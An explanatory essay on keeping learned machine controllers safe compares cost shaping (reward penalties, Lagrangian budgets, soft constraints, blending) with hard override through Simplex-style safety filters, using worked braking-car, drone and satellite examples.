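# Keeping a learned controller safe: cost shaping and hard override compared

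## An advisor that performs well and a controller that can be proved safe

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for its motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers increasingly build controllers by training neural networks on data or in simulation, and on hard tasks the trained controller often outperforms anything they could have written by hand. But they usually cannot prove that it will never crash the machine. A common remedy is to put two controllers in the same machine. The learned controller, called the advisor, performs well but has no safety guarantee, so its commands are treated only as proposals. The safety controller is much simpler, and engineers can prove, under a stated model of the machine, that it avoids failure.

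The advisor and the controller can be joined through cost shaping or hard override. Cost shaping combines safety and performance as weighted terms in one objective, and an optimiser balances them. Hard override blocks any action that fails a safety check, however large its expected benefit. The two methods give different guarantees and reduce performance by different amounts.

### Why the better controller is the harder one to verify

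A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Engineers who write the rule themselves can usually explain why each part is there. Much of a trained policy's behaviour comes from the training data and never appears in a specification. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the safety problem to this. The argument for safety can be no better than the data, which are thinnest on rare, dangerous situations because those cost the most to collect. Conditions also drift after training ends, and the network is at least partly a black box, without the first-principles equations that classical control theory uses to build its proofs.

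Testing cannot replace the missing proof of safety at the failure rates that matter. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, roughly one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A billion hours is about 114,000 years. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates that testing would take hundreds of millions of miles. A retrained network is strictly speaking a different controller, so the miles driven before retraining do not simply carry over.

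Some methods can prove properties of a neural network directly. Hobbs and colleagues mention several, but add that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that each family of learning methods offers once the controller is running. The entry for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error without a model of the machine, is "none intrinsic". Timing is also a problem, because a correct braking command that arrives late may be as bad as a wrong one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are designed for a good average response time, while their worst-case response time can vary.

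The safety controller avoids most of this because it does so little. F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that performs only one manoeuvre. It rolls the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The advisor in that case was the pilot, whom nobody had to verify. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the main attraction of this arrangement is that the proof covers only the safety mechanism, so it gets no harder as the advisor grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the advisor.

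The safety controller is bad at the machine's actual task. It may only brake, hover or halt, and a machine that did nothing else would be safe but useless. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the extreme example of a robot that avoids every collision by never moving. It also describes prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

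So the pairing makes sense only when a simple controller can't do the whole job and engineers can't exhaustively verify the advisor. Otherwise, Hobbs and colleagues advise against a runtime safety mechanism, because it adds cost, components that can fail and openings for an attacker.

### Origin and names

The idea is older than deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, introduced the Simplex architecture in the mid-1990s; Hobbs and colleagues cite their 1995 technical report. A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple controller, and a decision module that switches from the complex one to the simple one when danger is near. According to Nesti and colleagues, its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machine was running. Sha later summed up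 the principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using simplicity to control complexity". *S3A* (2012), which uses the same architecture against malware, lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its early uses. Learning came later and made the old problem more pressing, a point that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) makes about unverified algorithms in general.

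Several fields have since reinvented the idea under different names. Aerospace engineers call it runtime assurance, reinforcement learning researchers call it shielding, and control theorists usually call it safety filtering. A safety filter is the runtime part that checks each proposed action and then passes, corrects or replaces it. The advisor is also called the primary, advanced, complex or high-performance controller, and the safety controller is also called the backup, recovery, reversionary or high-assurance controller. "Baseline controller" has been used for both. Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names for the advisor, while *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the backup.

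### Free of collision and already lost

To prove anything about safety, engineers first have to say what they mean by it, and the obvious definition turns out to be wrong. The *state* is the list of quantities that suffices to predict what the machine does next. The *action* is what the controller can set at each step. The *model* gives the next state from the present state and action:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

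Here x is the state, u is the action, k is the step number, and d is anything the engineers cannot predict, such as wind or worn motors. The *failure set* F contains the states the machine must never enter.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its state is the gap g to the obstacle and its speed v. Its action is an acceleration a, which it holds for half a second until the next command, and it can brake at up to 5 m/s². The failure set is every state with g < 0. This example leaves out d for now.

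A state outside F is not necessarily safe, because a collision may already be unavoidable. When the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it has not hit anything, so its state is outside F. But braking at 5 m/s², the most any command can achieve, takes only 2 · 5 · 30 = 300 off the square of its speed over that distance. That leaves 400 − 300 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

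A usable definition therefore has to look ahead, in principle forever, which can't be checked step by step. Safety is instead defined for a whole set of states. A *safe set* contains no failure states, and from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the machine in the set for the next step. A machine that starts in the set can therefore stay there indefinitely. Mathematicians call such a set controlled-invariant. The safety controller carries out the *backup manoeuvre*, which is the action or sequence of actions that keeps the machine in the set.

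For the car the backup manoeuvre is full braking. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2·5) metres, which at 20 m/s is 40 m, and this suggests the set

S = { (g, v) : g ≥ v²/10 }

The proof that S is safe takes one line of algebra. Half a second of full braking lowers the speed from v to v − 2.5 and uses up 0.5v − 0.625 metres of road. The new stopping distance is

(v − 2.5)²/10 = v²/10 − (0.5v − 0.625)

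so the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the gap does. A car that had room to stop before the half-second still has room after it. (Below 2.5 m/s the car comes to rest within the half-second and the matter is settled.) Nobody can write a proof like this about a network with a million weights, and here it needs only school physics.

S is also the largest safe set, called the *viability kernel*, because even full braking fails in every state outside it. There are many smaller safe sets, such as all the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle, or all those from which it could stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². A check based on the second of these sets would require 80 m at 20 m/s, twice what the car needs. It would start to interfere with the advisor 40 m early without preventing any more collisions in the model.

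Engineers want the largest safe set, but for most machines they cannot compute it. Hsu and colleagues describe the general method, which works backwards from the failure set over a grid of states. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so in practice the method handles only about six. A car on a straight road has two. For a machine with more, such as a walking robot, designers settle for a smaller set or have the computer simulate the backup manoeuvre from a given state to check that it ends somewhere harmless, such as at rest.

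### Testing one command

A filter has to judge commands, and for that it is not enough that the car is in S at the moment. Suppose the advisor proposes an acceleration a at 20 m/s. After half a second the car is moving at 20 + 0.5a. It has covered 20 · 0.5 + ½ · a · 0.5² metres, which is 10 + 0.125a. The command is acceptable if the car could still stop from there:

(20 + 0.5a)²/10 ≤ g − (10 + 0.125a)

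At a gap of 52 m, this condition becomes 0.025a² + 2.125a − 2 ≤ 0, which holds when a is at most about +0.93 m/s². If the advisor commands +2 m/s², the car will reach 21 m/s with 41.75 m of road left but will need 44.1 m to stop. The command fails the check, even though the car had 12 m more than its stopping distance when the advisor issued it. At 50 m, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 45 m, it must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more, and at 40 m only full braking passes the check.

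By the algebra above, full braking always passes the test as long as the car is in S, so a filter that applies this test always has an acceptable command. The literature calls such a filter permissive because it intervenes only when the proposed command would take the car out of the largest safe set. The test checks only the end of the half-second, and Hsu and colleagues warn that a machine can be safe at every step and still fail between two of them. Checking the end is enough for the car because it only moves forward, so its gap is smallest then. A drone swerving around a pole can be closest to the pole partway through the interval, so the same check could miss a collision.

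The proof assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road where braking is half as strong, the car needs 80 m to stop, so the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this car.

### Cost or constraint

Designers can build safety into such a system in three places. They can put it in the advisor's training objective, so that the policy learns to avoid danger. They can put it in a runtime objective, which an optimiser solves again at every step. Or they can leave both objectives alone and check the output. Designers can combine these approaches, and Schoellig and colleagues list both soft constraints and safety filters as routes to safety for reinforcement learning with a learned model.

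Where safety enters matters less, though, than the form it takes. Let J be the cost of doing the task badly (time lost, say, or fuel burnt) and D some measure of danger. One can write

minimise J + λD

with a weight λ, or one can write

minimise J, subject to x(k) never being in F.

Under the first formula, a large enough reduction in J will outweigh some increase in D, however high the designer sets λ. The second formula rules out anything that leads into F, however much it would reduce J. Hsu and colleagues take the second view of what they call safety-critical systems, where safety is a hard requirement rather than a feature to trade off against others. A constraint may require only that the probability of ever failing stay below some δ. It is still a constraint, because better performance does not justify a larger δ.

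The same question arises about the advice. Some designs treat the advisor's proposal as a command, which the machine carries out as it stands unless something stops it. Others treat it as a preference, and departing from it is one more cost to keep small. Put the two questions together and the main designs fall into place:

| Design | Safety is | The advice is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety penalty: a cost for danger in the advisor's own objective | a term in the cost | a command |
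| Advice weight: a trade-off between the proposal and the safety controller's action | a term in the cost | a term in the cost |
| Switching: the safety controller takes over when the check fails | a constraint | a command, until it fails |
| Smallest correction: the nearest action that passes the check replaces the proposal | a constraint | a term in the cost |

The first two rows are cost shaping and the last two are hard override. When the advisor outputs +2 m/s² at 52 m, switching brakes the car at 5 m/s², while the smallest correction lets it accelerate at 0.93 m/s². Both keep the car in S. The behavior of the two cost-shaping designs at 52 m depends on the weights, and their formulas don't include S unless the designer finds a way to add it.

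## Penalising danger in the advisor's objective

One way to make a learned advisor avoid danger is to penalise failure during training. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a numerical reward r that the policy receives at every step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards. A reward that comes k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A safety penalty p changes only the reward on steps that take the machine into the failure set F, from r to r − p. Nothing checks the finished policy's commands, so its avoidance of F depends entirely on p.

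How large should p be? Take a delivery robot that can use a shortcut. The shortcut earns a reward of 1 at once, and with probability 0.01 it leads to a crash ten steps later. The optimal policy avoids it only if the expected penalty outweighs the reward:

0.01 · γ¹⁰ · p > 1

At γ = 0.99, γ¹⁰ is about 0.904, so p has to exceed about 111. At γ = 0.9 it has to exceed about 287, although the shortcut and the crash are the same, because the heavier discount leaves only 35% of the penalty after ten steps. If the crash has probability 0.0001, the threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 11,000. (These sums leave out the reward that a crashed robot can no longer earn, which would lower the thresholds somewhat.)

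The size of the crash penalty, p, determines how much crash risk is acceptable for a shortcut. With p = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the optimal policy takes a shortcut if its crash probability is below about 0.0011 and avoids it otherwise. A designer who chooses 1,000 because it looks big is also setting this threshold, probably without knowing it.

### Setting a budget and letting training find the penalty

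Designers who have no idea what p should be can often say how much danger they would tolerate. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets them state it directly. Besides the reward, each step carries a cost c ≥ 0, such as 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and the designer sets a budget d for the expected total:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and J_R and J_C are its expected total reward and cost. The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ:

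max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

If the cost is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, λ is the safety penalty under another name, except that training sets it. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. In its simplest form the adjustment is

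λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

with a small step size η and an estimate of J_C from recent episodes. The penalty rises while the policy overspends its budget and falls while it underspends.

Suppose the delivery robot's budget is one crash per 1,000 trips, with γ = 0.99 and a crash probability of 0.01. While λ is below 111, the optimal policy takes the shortcut every time and crashes on one trip in 100, ten times the budget, so λ rises. Above 111, the optimal policy never takes the shortcut and never crashes, so λ falls again. The best policy within the budget takes the shortcut at random on one trip in ten. No value of λ makes that policy the only optimal one, because at the threshold every mixture of the two routes scores the same. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show the same thing with a two-action example in *Safe Value Functions*, and conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool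 for tasks that allow some risk.

A moving penalty causes further problems in real training runs. Standard updates may overshoot the constraint and oscillate around it, according to *CSPO* (2026). In algorithms that estimate reward and penalty together in one network, a large change in λ makes all the old estimates wrong, and the network relearns them slowly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) aims to remove this drawback. The policy can also break the constraint while λ is still adapting, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against confusing Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter.

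A policy that keeps to its budget can still be dangerous, because the budget applies to the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that runs for 100 episodes. Ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. The Lagrangian update depends only on J_C − d, so two policies with the same mean cost change λ by the same amount, however their costs are distributed across episodes.

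Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measure the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, called *conditional value at risk*, which is 100 in the example. The gap between this figure and the overall average also occurs in trained policies. On one simulated navigation task, policies from a standard constrained algorithm had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

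A smaller d lowers the average cost the policy is allowed, but the policy can still incur all of it in one disaster every thousand trips. Setting d = 0 rules this out in theory, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the policy practically never incurs it. But J_C − d can then never be negative, so the update never lowers λ, and it is not obvious that any finite λ would be enough to enforce the constraint.

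### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the designer maximises return over only those controllers that never enter F from any state in the viability kernel, the largest safe set. In the second, any controller is allowed and failure incurs a penalty p. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a finite p is enough to ensure that every solution of the second problem also solves the first.

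Under the following assumptions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty p above it, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem avoid failure and earn the highest return that any safe controller can earn. The model must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Rewards must be bounded, failure must end the run, the machine must start inside the viability kernel, and an optimal controller must exist. Outside the kernel, where failure is unavoidable by definition, it must occur within some fixed number of steps T_f, whatever the controller does.

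The proof compares a step that leaves the kernel with a step that stays in it. Let R be the largest reward available outside the kernel. A machine out there collects at most R per step until it fails, and then it pays the penalty, so its value is at most

R · (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − p · γ^(T_f)

This bound falls without limit as p grows. Inside the kernel, a safe controller never pays the penalty, so the best return it can earn does not depend on p. Call the lowest such return over all states in the kernel V_min. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying from every state, even if the step out carries the largest reward and the step that stays in carries the smallest. Solving for p gives

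p* = [ R · (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

where r_out is the largest reward on any step that ends outside the kernel and r_in the smallest on any step that ends inside it. Above p*, an optimal controller never leaves the kernel and so never pays. It is then the best of the safe controllers, by the original reward. Raising p further lowers only the values of states that the controller never visits, which is why a larger penalty does no harm in theory.

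The car that drives towards a stationary obstacle meets these assumptions. In this example, its top speed is 20 m/s and it earns a reward of v/20 for each half-second step. Outside its safe set S, even full braking ends in a collision within 4 seconds, or eight steps, so T_f = 8. R and r_out are 1, while V_min and r_in are 0 because a car standing at the obstacle is safe and earns nothing. The formula gives p* ≈ 10.5 at γ = 0.99, about 17 at γ = 0.9 and about 247 at γ = 0.6, where eight steps of discounting reduce a penalty to less than 2% of its value. This penalty is guaranteed to be sufficient, but a smaller p may also work.

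Massiani and colleagues computed the exact values for a simplified satellite with two state variables, its distance from the planet and its radial speed. The satellite fails if its distance drops to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it is out of radio range. The discount factor was 0.6. They gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was within one unit of a target distance of 10, at any speed. A satellite passing through that band too fast to be saved therefore still collected reward. With p = 1, some doomed states had a higher value than some safe ones. Only at p = 111 was the value function safe everywhere, so the penalty had to be more than a hundred times the reward. (That the shortcut also gave 111 is a coincidence.)

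The threshold depends on the reward function as well as on the danger. A second version reduced the satellite's reward for high speed and thruster use. This lowered the reward in some safe states, and the necessary penalty rose to 136. In a third version, the satellite earned a reward only for reaching equilibrium at the target distance. Any positive penalty was enough, because a satellite that was bound to fail could never earn that reward.

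Making the controller more far-sighted usually lowers the threshold, p*, but it can also raise it. In another of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it drives to the far end and gains reward while it falls off. Crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and falling takes 1. Their formula puts p* at about 59 when the discount has a time constant of 0.2, because the robot heavily discounts the penalty at the end of the fall. The threshold drops to about 4.4 at a time constant of 1, then rises to about 5.4 at 10, because the reward lost over the whole crossing now counts against staying on the shelf.

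The result depends mainly on the assumption that the model is deterministic. In such a model, a machine that leaves the kernel is certain to fail, so it incurs the full penalty p, reduced only by the discount. On the delivery robot's shortcut, a crash is not certain, so the expected penalty falls to a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of that. The threshold therefore grows in inverse proportion to the crash probability, with no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to machines with disturbances, provided there is a set of states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. The shortcut example suggests that the threshold would then depend on the rarest failure in the model, whose probability engineers are least likely to know.

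The assumption about T_f conflicts with many standard models. For example, in the inverted pendulum, a common model of walking, some states lead to an unavoidable fall that takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues regard this as a fault of the model near the edge of the kernel. They cite calculations in which any walker that can avoid falling can also stop within two steps.

### How heavy a soft constraint must be

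Penalties also appear in controllers that involve no training. *Model predictive control* uses a model of the machine to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first action and then plans again. Safety limits enter as constraints g_j(z) ≤ 0 on the plan z. Designers often soften them, because a disturbance can put the machine in a state from which no plan meets every limit, and the optimiser would then have nothing to return. The softened problem lets the plan exceed limit j by an amount δ_j and charges σ for each unit of excess:

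minimise f(z) + σ · Σ δ_j, subject to g_j(z) ≤ δ_j and δ_j ≥ 0

where f(z) is the ordinary cost of the plan. If σ is too small, the optimiser will buy violations. The exact-penalty theorem gives the size at which it stops.

Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the theorem for convex problems, where f and every g_j are convex, so any plan that is at least as good as all nearby plans is also the best overall. They assume that an optimal plan exists and that *strong duality* holds with a finite *Lagrange multiplier* μ_j for each constraint. The multiplier is roughly the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as limit j is loosened. If σ exceeds every multiplier, the softened problem has exactly the same solutions as the hard one.

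The reason is short. Write f* for the cost of the best plan that respects all the limits. Strong duality implies that every plan z, including those that break the limits, satisfies

f(z) ≥ f* − Σ μ_j · g_j(z)

Exceeding limit j by one unit can therefore improve the objective by at most μ_j, while the softened objective adds a penalty of σ for that unit. When σ > μ_j for every j, the penalty for any violation is larger than the improvement, so a plan that breaks any limit scores worse than f*. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) sets out this argument with a separate weight for each constraint, which has to exceed only that constraint's multiplier.

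At 20 m/s and a gap of 52 m, the largest acceleration that kept the car in S was 0.93 m/s². Suppose a planner's cost is (a − 2)², which is lowest at an acceleration of 2 m/s². Raising the limit from 0.93 reduces this cost at an initial rate of 2 · (2 − 0.93) = 2.14, which is the multiplier. With σ = 1 the planner chooses 1.5 m/s², well over the limit. With σ = 2 it chooses 1.0 m/s². With any σ above 2.14 it chooses 0.93 m/s², as it would under a hard constraint.

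A penalty on the square of the violation never brings the result all the way to the limit. A weight of 100 produces 0.94 m/s², and larger weights only bring the result closer, because the square of a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective.

The multiplier changes with the state. At a gap of 45 m, the car must brake at 2.4 m/s² or more, and the multiplier is 2 · (2 + 2.4) = 8.8. If a designer had tested the car at 52 m and chosen a weight of σ = 3, the car would accelerate at 0.5 m/s² at 45 m. Half a second later, it would need 41.0 m to stop but have only 34.9 m of road left. The weight must therefore exceed the largest multiplier over all states in which the hard problem has a solution. For this car, the largest multiplier is 14, which occurs at the edge of S, where the car must brake fully.

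Larger problems rarely allow such a calculation. Jerez and colleagues note that the bound is generally unknown in advance and that designers treat σ as a tuning parameter. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) give a procedure for finding a bound in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, but it has to list every possible combination of active constraints. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) report in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* that the procedure's inventors judged it computationally intensive.

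A very large σ avoids the calculation. Falsone and colleagues prove, for a standard class of these problems with quadratic costs and linear constraints, that as the weight grows without limit, the solution approaches the hard-constrained one wherever that exists. Where no such solution exists, it approaches the plan with the smallest total violation, so the machine still gets a sensible command in a state where a hard constraint would leave the optimiser without an answer. The drawback is that in those states a very large weight may increase computing time by making the optimiser need more iterations, as *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out.

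A large enough performance gain could still outweigh either penalty, but no available gain is that large in the problems the two theorems cover.

### What changes when the controller has to learn

Both theorems describe exact optima, and computing p* requires T_f, V_min and the viability kernel, which designers seldom have. A designer who knew the kernel could check every command against it at runtime and would have much less need for a penalty. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain, and they offer it mainly as a guide to designing rewards. One implication is that designers should penalise the earliest event that makes failure unavoidable. If the delivery robot's crash became inevitable when the robot entered the shortcut, penalising it at that point would lower the threshold at γ = 0.9 from 287 to 100. Some designs apply the penalty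 earlier still, whenever the advisor triggers a safety filter.

A very large penalty can hamper learning by trial and error, even though it does no harm in theory. The shortcut has a crash probability of 0.0001, so a robot that has tried it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never having crashed. Without a crash in its data, the robot estimates the shortcut's value at +1, whether p is 11,000 or 11 million. When a crash does occur, the estimate drops sharply. Even with p at its threshold, the return from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 100, which makes it hard to learn whether a reward of 1 is worth the risk. Massiani and colleagues name poor exploration and badly conditioned optimisation as risks of an oversized penalty. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, so the problem of computing it remains.

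Tetteh and Fleming found a related problem when they tightened constraints on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. They tried four families of methods, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As each method penalised cost more strongly, the return approached zero and the policies practically stopped doing the task, but the worst tenth of episodes still incurred several times the budgeted cost.

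On simulated running robots with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods, including ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower internal budget, brought the worst tenth within budget and kept the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that penalties succeed where episodes that are both safe and productive are common enough for the policy to produce them reliably. Their evidence is a correlation across a small number of tasks, but the idea would explain why designers' experience with penalties varies so much. Massiani and colleagues point to a 2019 benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed an algorithm built for constrained problems.

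The last difference between the theorem and practice comes from the neural network. The proof assumes that training can lower the values of states outside the kernel without affecting those inside. For the car at 20 m/s and γ = 0.99, the true value drops by roughly nine-tenths of p between a gap of 40 m, where it can just stop, and 39 m, where it can't. A network stores all its values in the same weights and tends to smooth out this drop. Lowering the estimate at 39 m also lowers it at 41 m, which makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Raising the estimate at 41 m also raises it at 39 m, which can make a state where a crash is unavoidable look acceptable.

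Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes a controller of this kind safe. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) say that the general practice of adding weighted penalty terms to a training loss offers no guarantees once the controller is deployed.

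## Weighing the advice against the safe action

The second form of cost shaping works while the machine is running and needs no training of its own. Both controllers compute an action at every step. The advisor proposes u_advisor, the safety controller proposes u_safe, and the machine carries out the action u that minimises

w·|u − u_advisor|² + (1 − w)·|u − u_safe|²

The *advice weight* w lies between 0 and 1. A high w makes it expensive to depart from the advice, and a low w makes it expensive to depart from the safe action. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u is zero:

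2w·(u − u_advisor) + 2(1 − w)·(u − u_safe) = 0

The terms in u add up to 2u, which leaves

u = w·u_advisor + (1 − w)·u_safe

The objective is bowl-shaped, so this is its only minimum. The optimisation therefore comes down to a weighted average, or blend, of the two proposals. (The squares matter here. With plain distances, the cheapest action would be whichever proposal had more than half the weight, and the machine would simply obey that controller.)

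In *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cheng, Verma and colleagues proved this for a trained policy blended with a hand-designed controller. They wanted to make training less erratic, and the blend multiplies the variance that training causes in the policy by w², so w = 0.5 cuts it to a quarter. They also showed that, of all the actions within a certain distance of the hand-designed controller's action, the blend is the closest to the advice. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) gives the same result for a weight that varies with the state.

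### One weight for every gap

Take the car driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The advisor proposes +2 m/s² and the safety controller −5 m/s², so the blend is an acceleration of 7w − 5. The earlier test, whether the car could still stop after half a second of this command, gives the largest safe weight at each gap:

| Gap | Largest acceleration that passes | Largest w that passes |
|---|---|---|
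| 52 m | +0.93 m/s² | about 0.85 |
| 50 m | 0 m/s² | 0.71 |
| 46 m | −1.93 m/s² | 0.44 |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | 0 |

With w = 0.5, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². This passes at 52 m and 50 m but fails at 46 m, because half a second later the car has 36.2 m of road left and needs 37.1 m to stop.

Passing at 52 m doesn't keep the car safe for long either. If both controllers repeat their proposals, the car leaves its safe set S one second later and eventually hits the obstacle at 15.6 m/s. At the edge of S only w = 0 passes, so the only fixed weight that is safe in every state gives the advisor no influence. Yet any weight below 0.71 also slows the car on an empty road, because this safety controller always brakes.

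The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on the advice as the car approaches the obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) says that such designs produce smoother commands than switching does, but that it is hard to choose a weighting function that makes the whole system provably safe. A function that is correct in every state may also have to bring in the safety controller earlier than necessary.

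For the car, the least cautious safe choice is the largest weight in the table. It produces the same command as the smallest correction, and finding it requires the safety check, so the safety comes from the check rather than from the weight.

### Two safe actions with an unsafe average

The car's acceptable accelerations form a continuous range, from full braking up to some limit, so a blend of two acceptable commands is also acceptable. If a machine can also swerve, such a blend may not be acceptable.

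Suppose a drone needs 1 m of clearance from a pole straight ahead. The advisor proposes passing 1.5 m to the left of it, and the safety controller 1.5 m to the right. Either would be safe. A blend that gives the advisor's action weight w passes 1.5·(2w − 1) metres to the left of the pole, so the drone hits the pole at w = 0.5 and passes too close at every weight between 0.17 and 0.83.

Researchers in shared control, where a person and a robot steer the same machine, have long known about this problem. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) tested for such failures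 in simulation by searching for scenarios that fail near obstacles, and found many collisions under linear blending.

A blend can also fail when the two controllers' commands conflict. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands may cancel each other, and that the machine may settle in a state that neither controller was steering toward.

### Consistency and robustness

How much should a machine trust advice of unknown quality? Computer scientists study this question under the name of *learning-augmented algorithms*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, brought their approach to control. They consider a linear machine,

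x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + d(k)

whose cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the action. The advice is a forecast of every future disturbance d. The advisor plans as if the forecast were correct. In place of the safety controller there is a standard linear controller, u = −K·x, which assumes no disturbances at all and has a proven limit on its cost.

For a given forecast error, a controller's *competitive ratio* is the smallest number C such that, whatever the disturbances, its total cost is at most C times the lowest cost achievable by knowing them all in advance. A controller is β-*consistent* if its ratio is at most β when the forecast is perfect, and γ-*robust* if its ratio is at most γ however wrong the forecast is. A controller that follows the forecast completely is 1-consistent, but a bad enough forecast makes its ratio unbounded. The linear controller has a bounded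 ratio but gains nothing from a good forecast.

Their *λ-confident control* blends the two with a fixed weight. (They write λ for w. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that conventions differ, and in its own notation a smaller λ means more trust.) They prove a bound on the excess over the optimal cost. Measured in units of the excess that the bound gives for the linear controller alone, it is

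w²·e + (1 − w)²

where e is the forecast error, suitably scaled. The first term is the price of trusting a bad forecast and the second is the price of distrusting a good one. With w = 0.5, a perfect forecast leaves an excess of 0.25. At e = 9 the bound is 2.5, two and a half times what it would be if the machine ignored the forecast. A second bound, which depends on the size of the forecasts but not on their error, limits the damage when e is very large.

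The best weight is 1/(1 + e), which reduces the bound to e/(1 + e), a value that never exceeds 1. Because e isn't known in advance, Li and colleagues also let the machine learn the weight. At each step it picks the weight that would have brought its past cost closest to the optimum. If every forecast so far has been twice the true disturbance, the formula gives w = 0.5, which corrects the error exactly. The bound is then e/(1 + e) plus a term that grows with how erratically the disturbances and forecasts vary. In simulations of a robot following a path and of a charging station for electric cars, the learned weight did nearly as well as the best fixed weight chosen in hindsight.

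Li and colleagues also describe a scheme that follows the forecast until its accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores it permanently. With a small enough threshold, the scheme is 1-consistent and almost as robust as the best controller without forecasts. This makes it close to perfect by the two definitions, even though it discards the advice at practically the first mistake. They see this as a weakness of the definitions, which cover only perfect forecasts and the worst case. The survey similarly notes that an optimal combination of consistency and robustness may be brittle when the error is small but not zero.

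A bigger problem for safety is that the theory contains no failure set. Suppose the cost of each step is the square of a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. A hundred steps at 0.2 m cost 4 in total, and so does a single step at 2 m. If there is a wall 1.5 m from the centre, the car crashes only in the second case, but a bound on total cost can't distinguish the two.

### Stable apart, unstable together

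*Stability* is a different kind of guarantee. A controller stabilises a machine if it brings the state back to a target, here zero, from any starting state. A blend of two controllers may not stabilise the machine, even if each one does so on its own.

In one example, a machine's state is a pair of numbers (p, q). At each step, the first controller turns (p, q) into (4q, 0), and the second turns it into (0, 4p). Either controller alone brings the state to (0, 0) within two steps from any starting point. An equal blend of the two turns (p, q) into (2q, 2p), so a state of (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), then (4, 4), and keeps growing. Any weight between about 0.07 and 0.93 makes the machine unstable.

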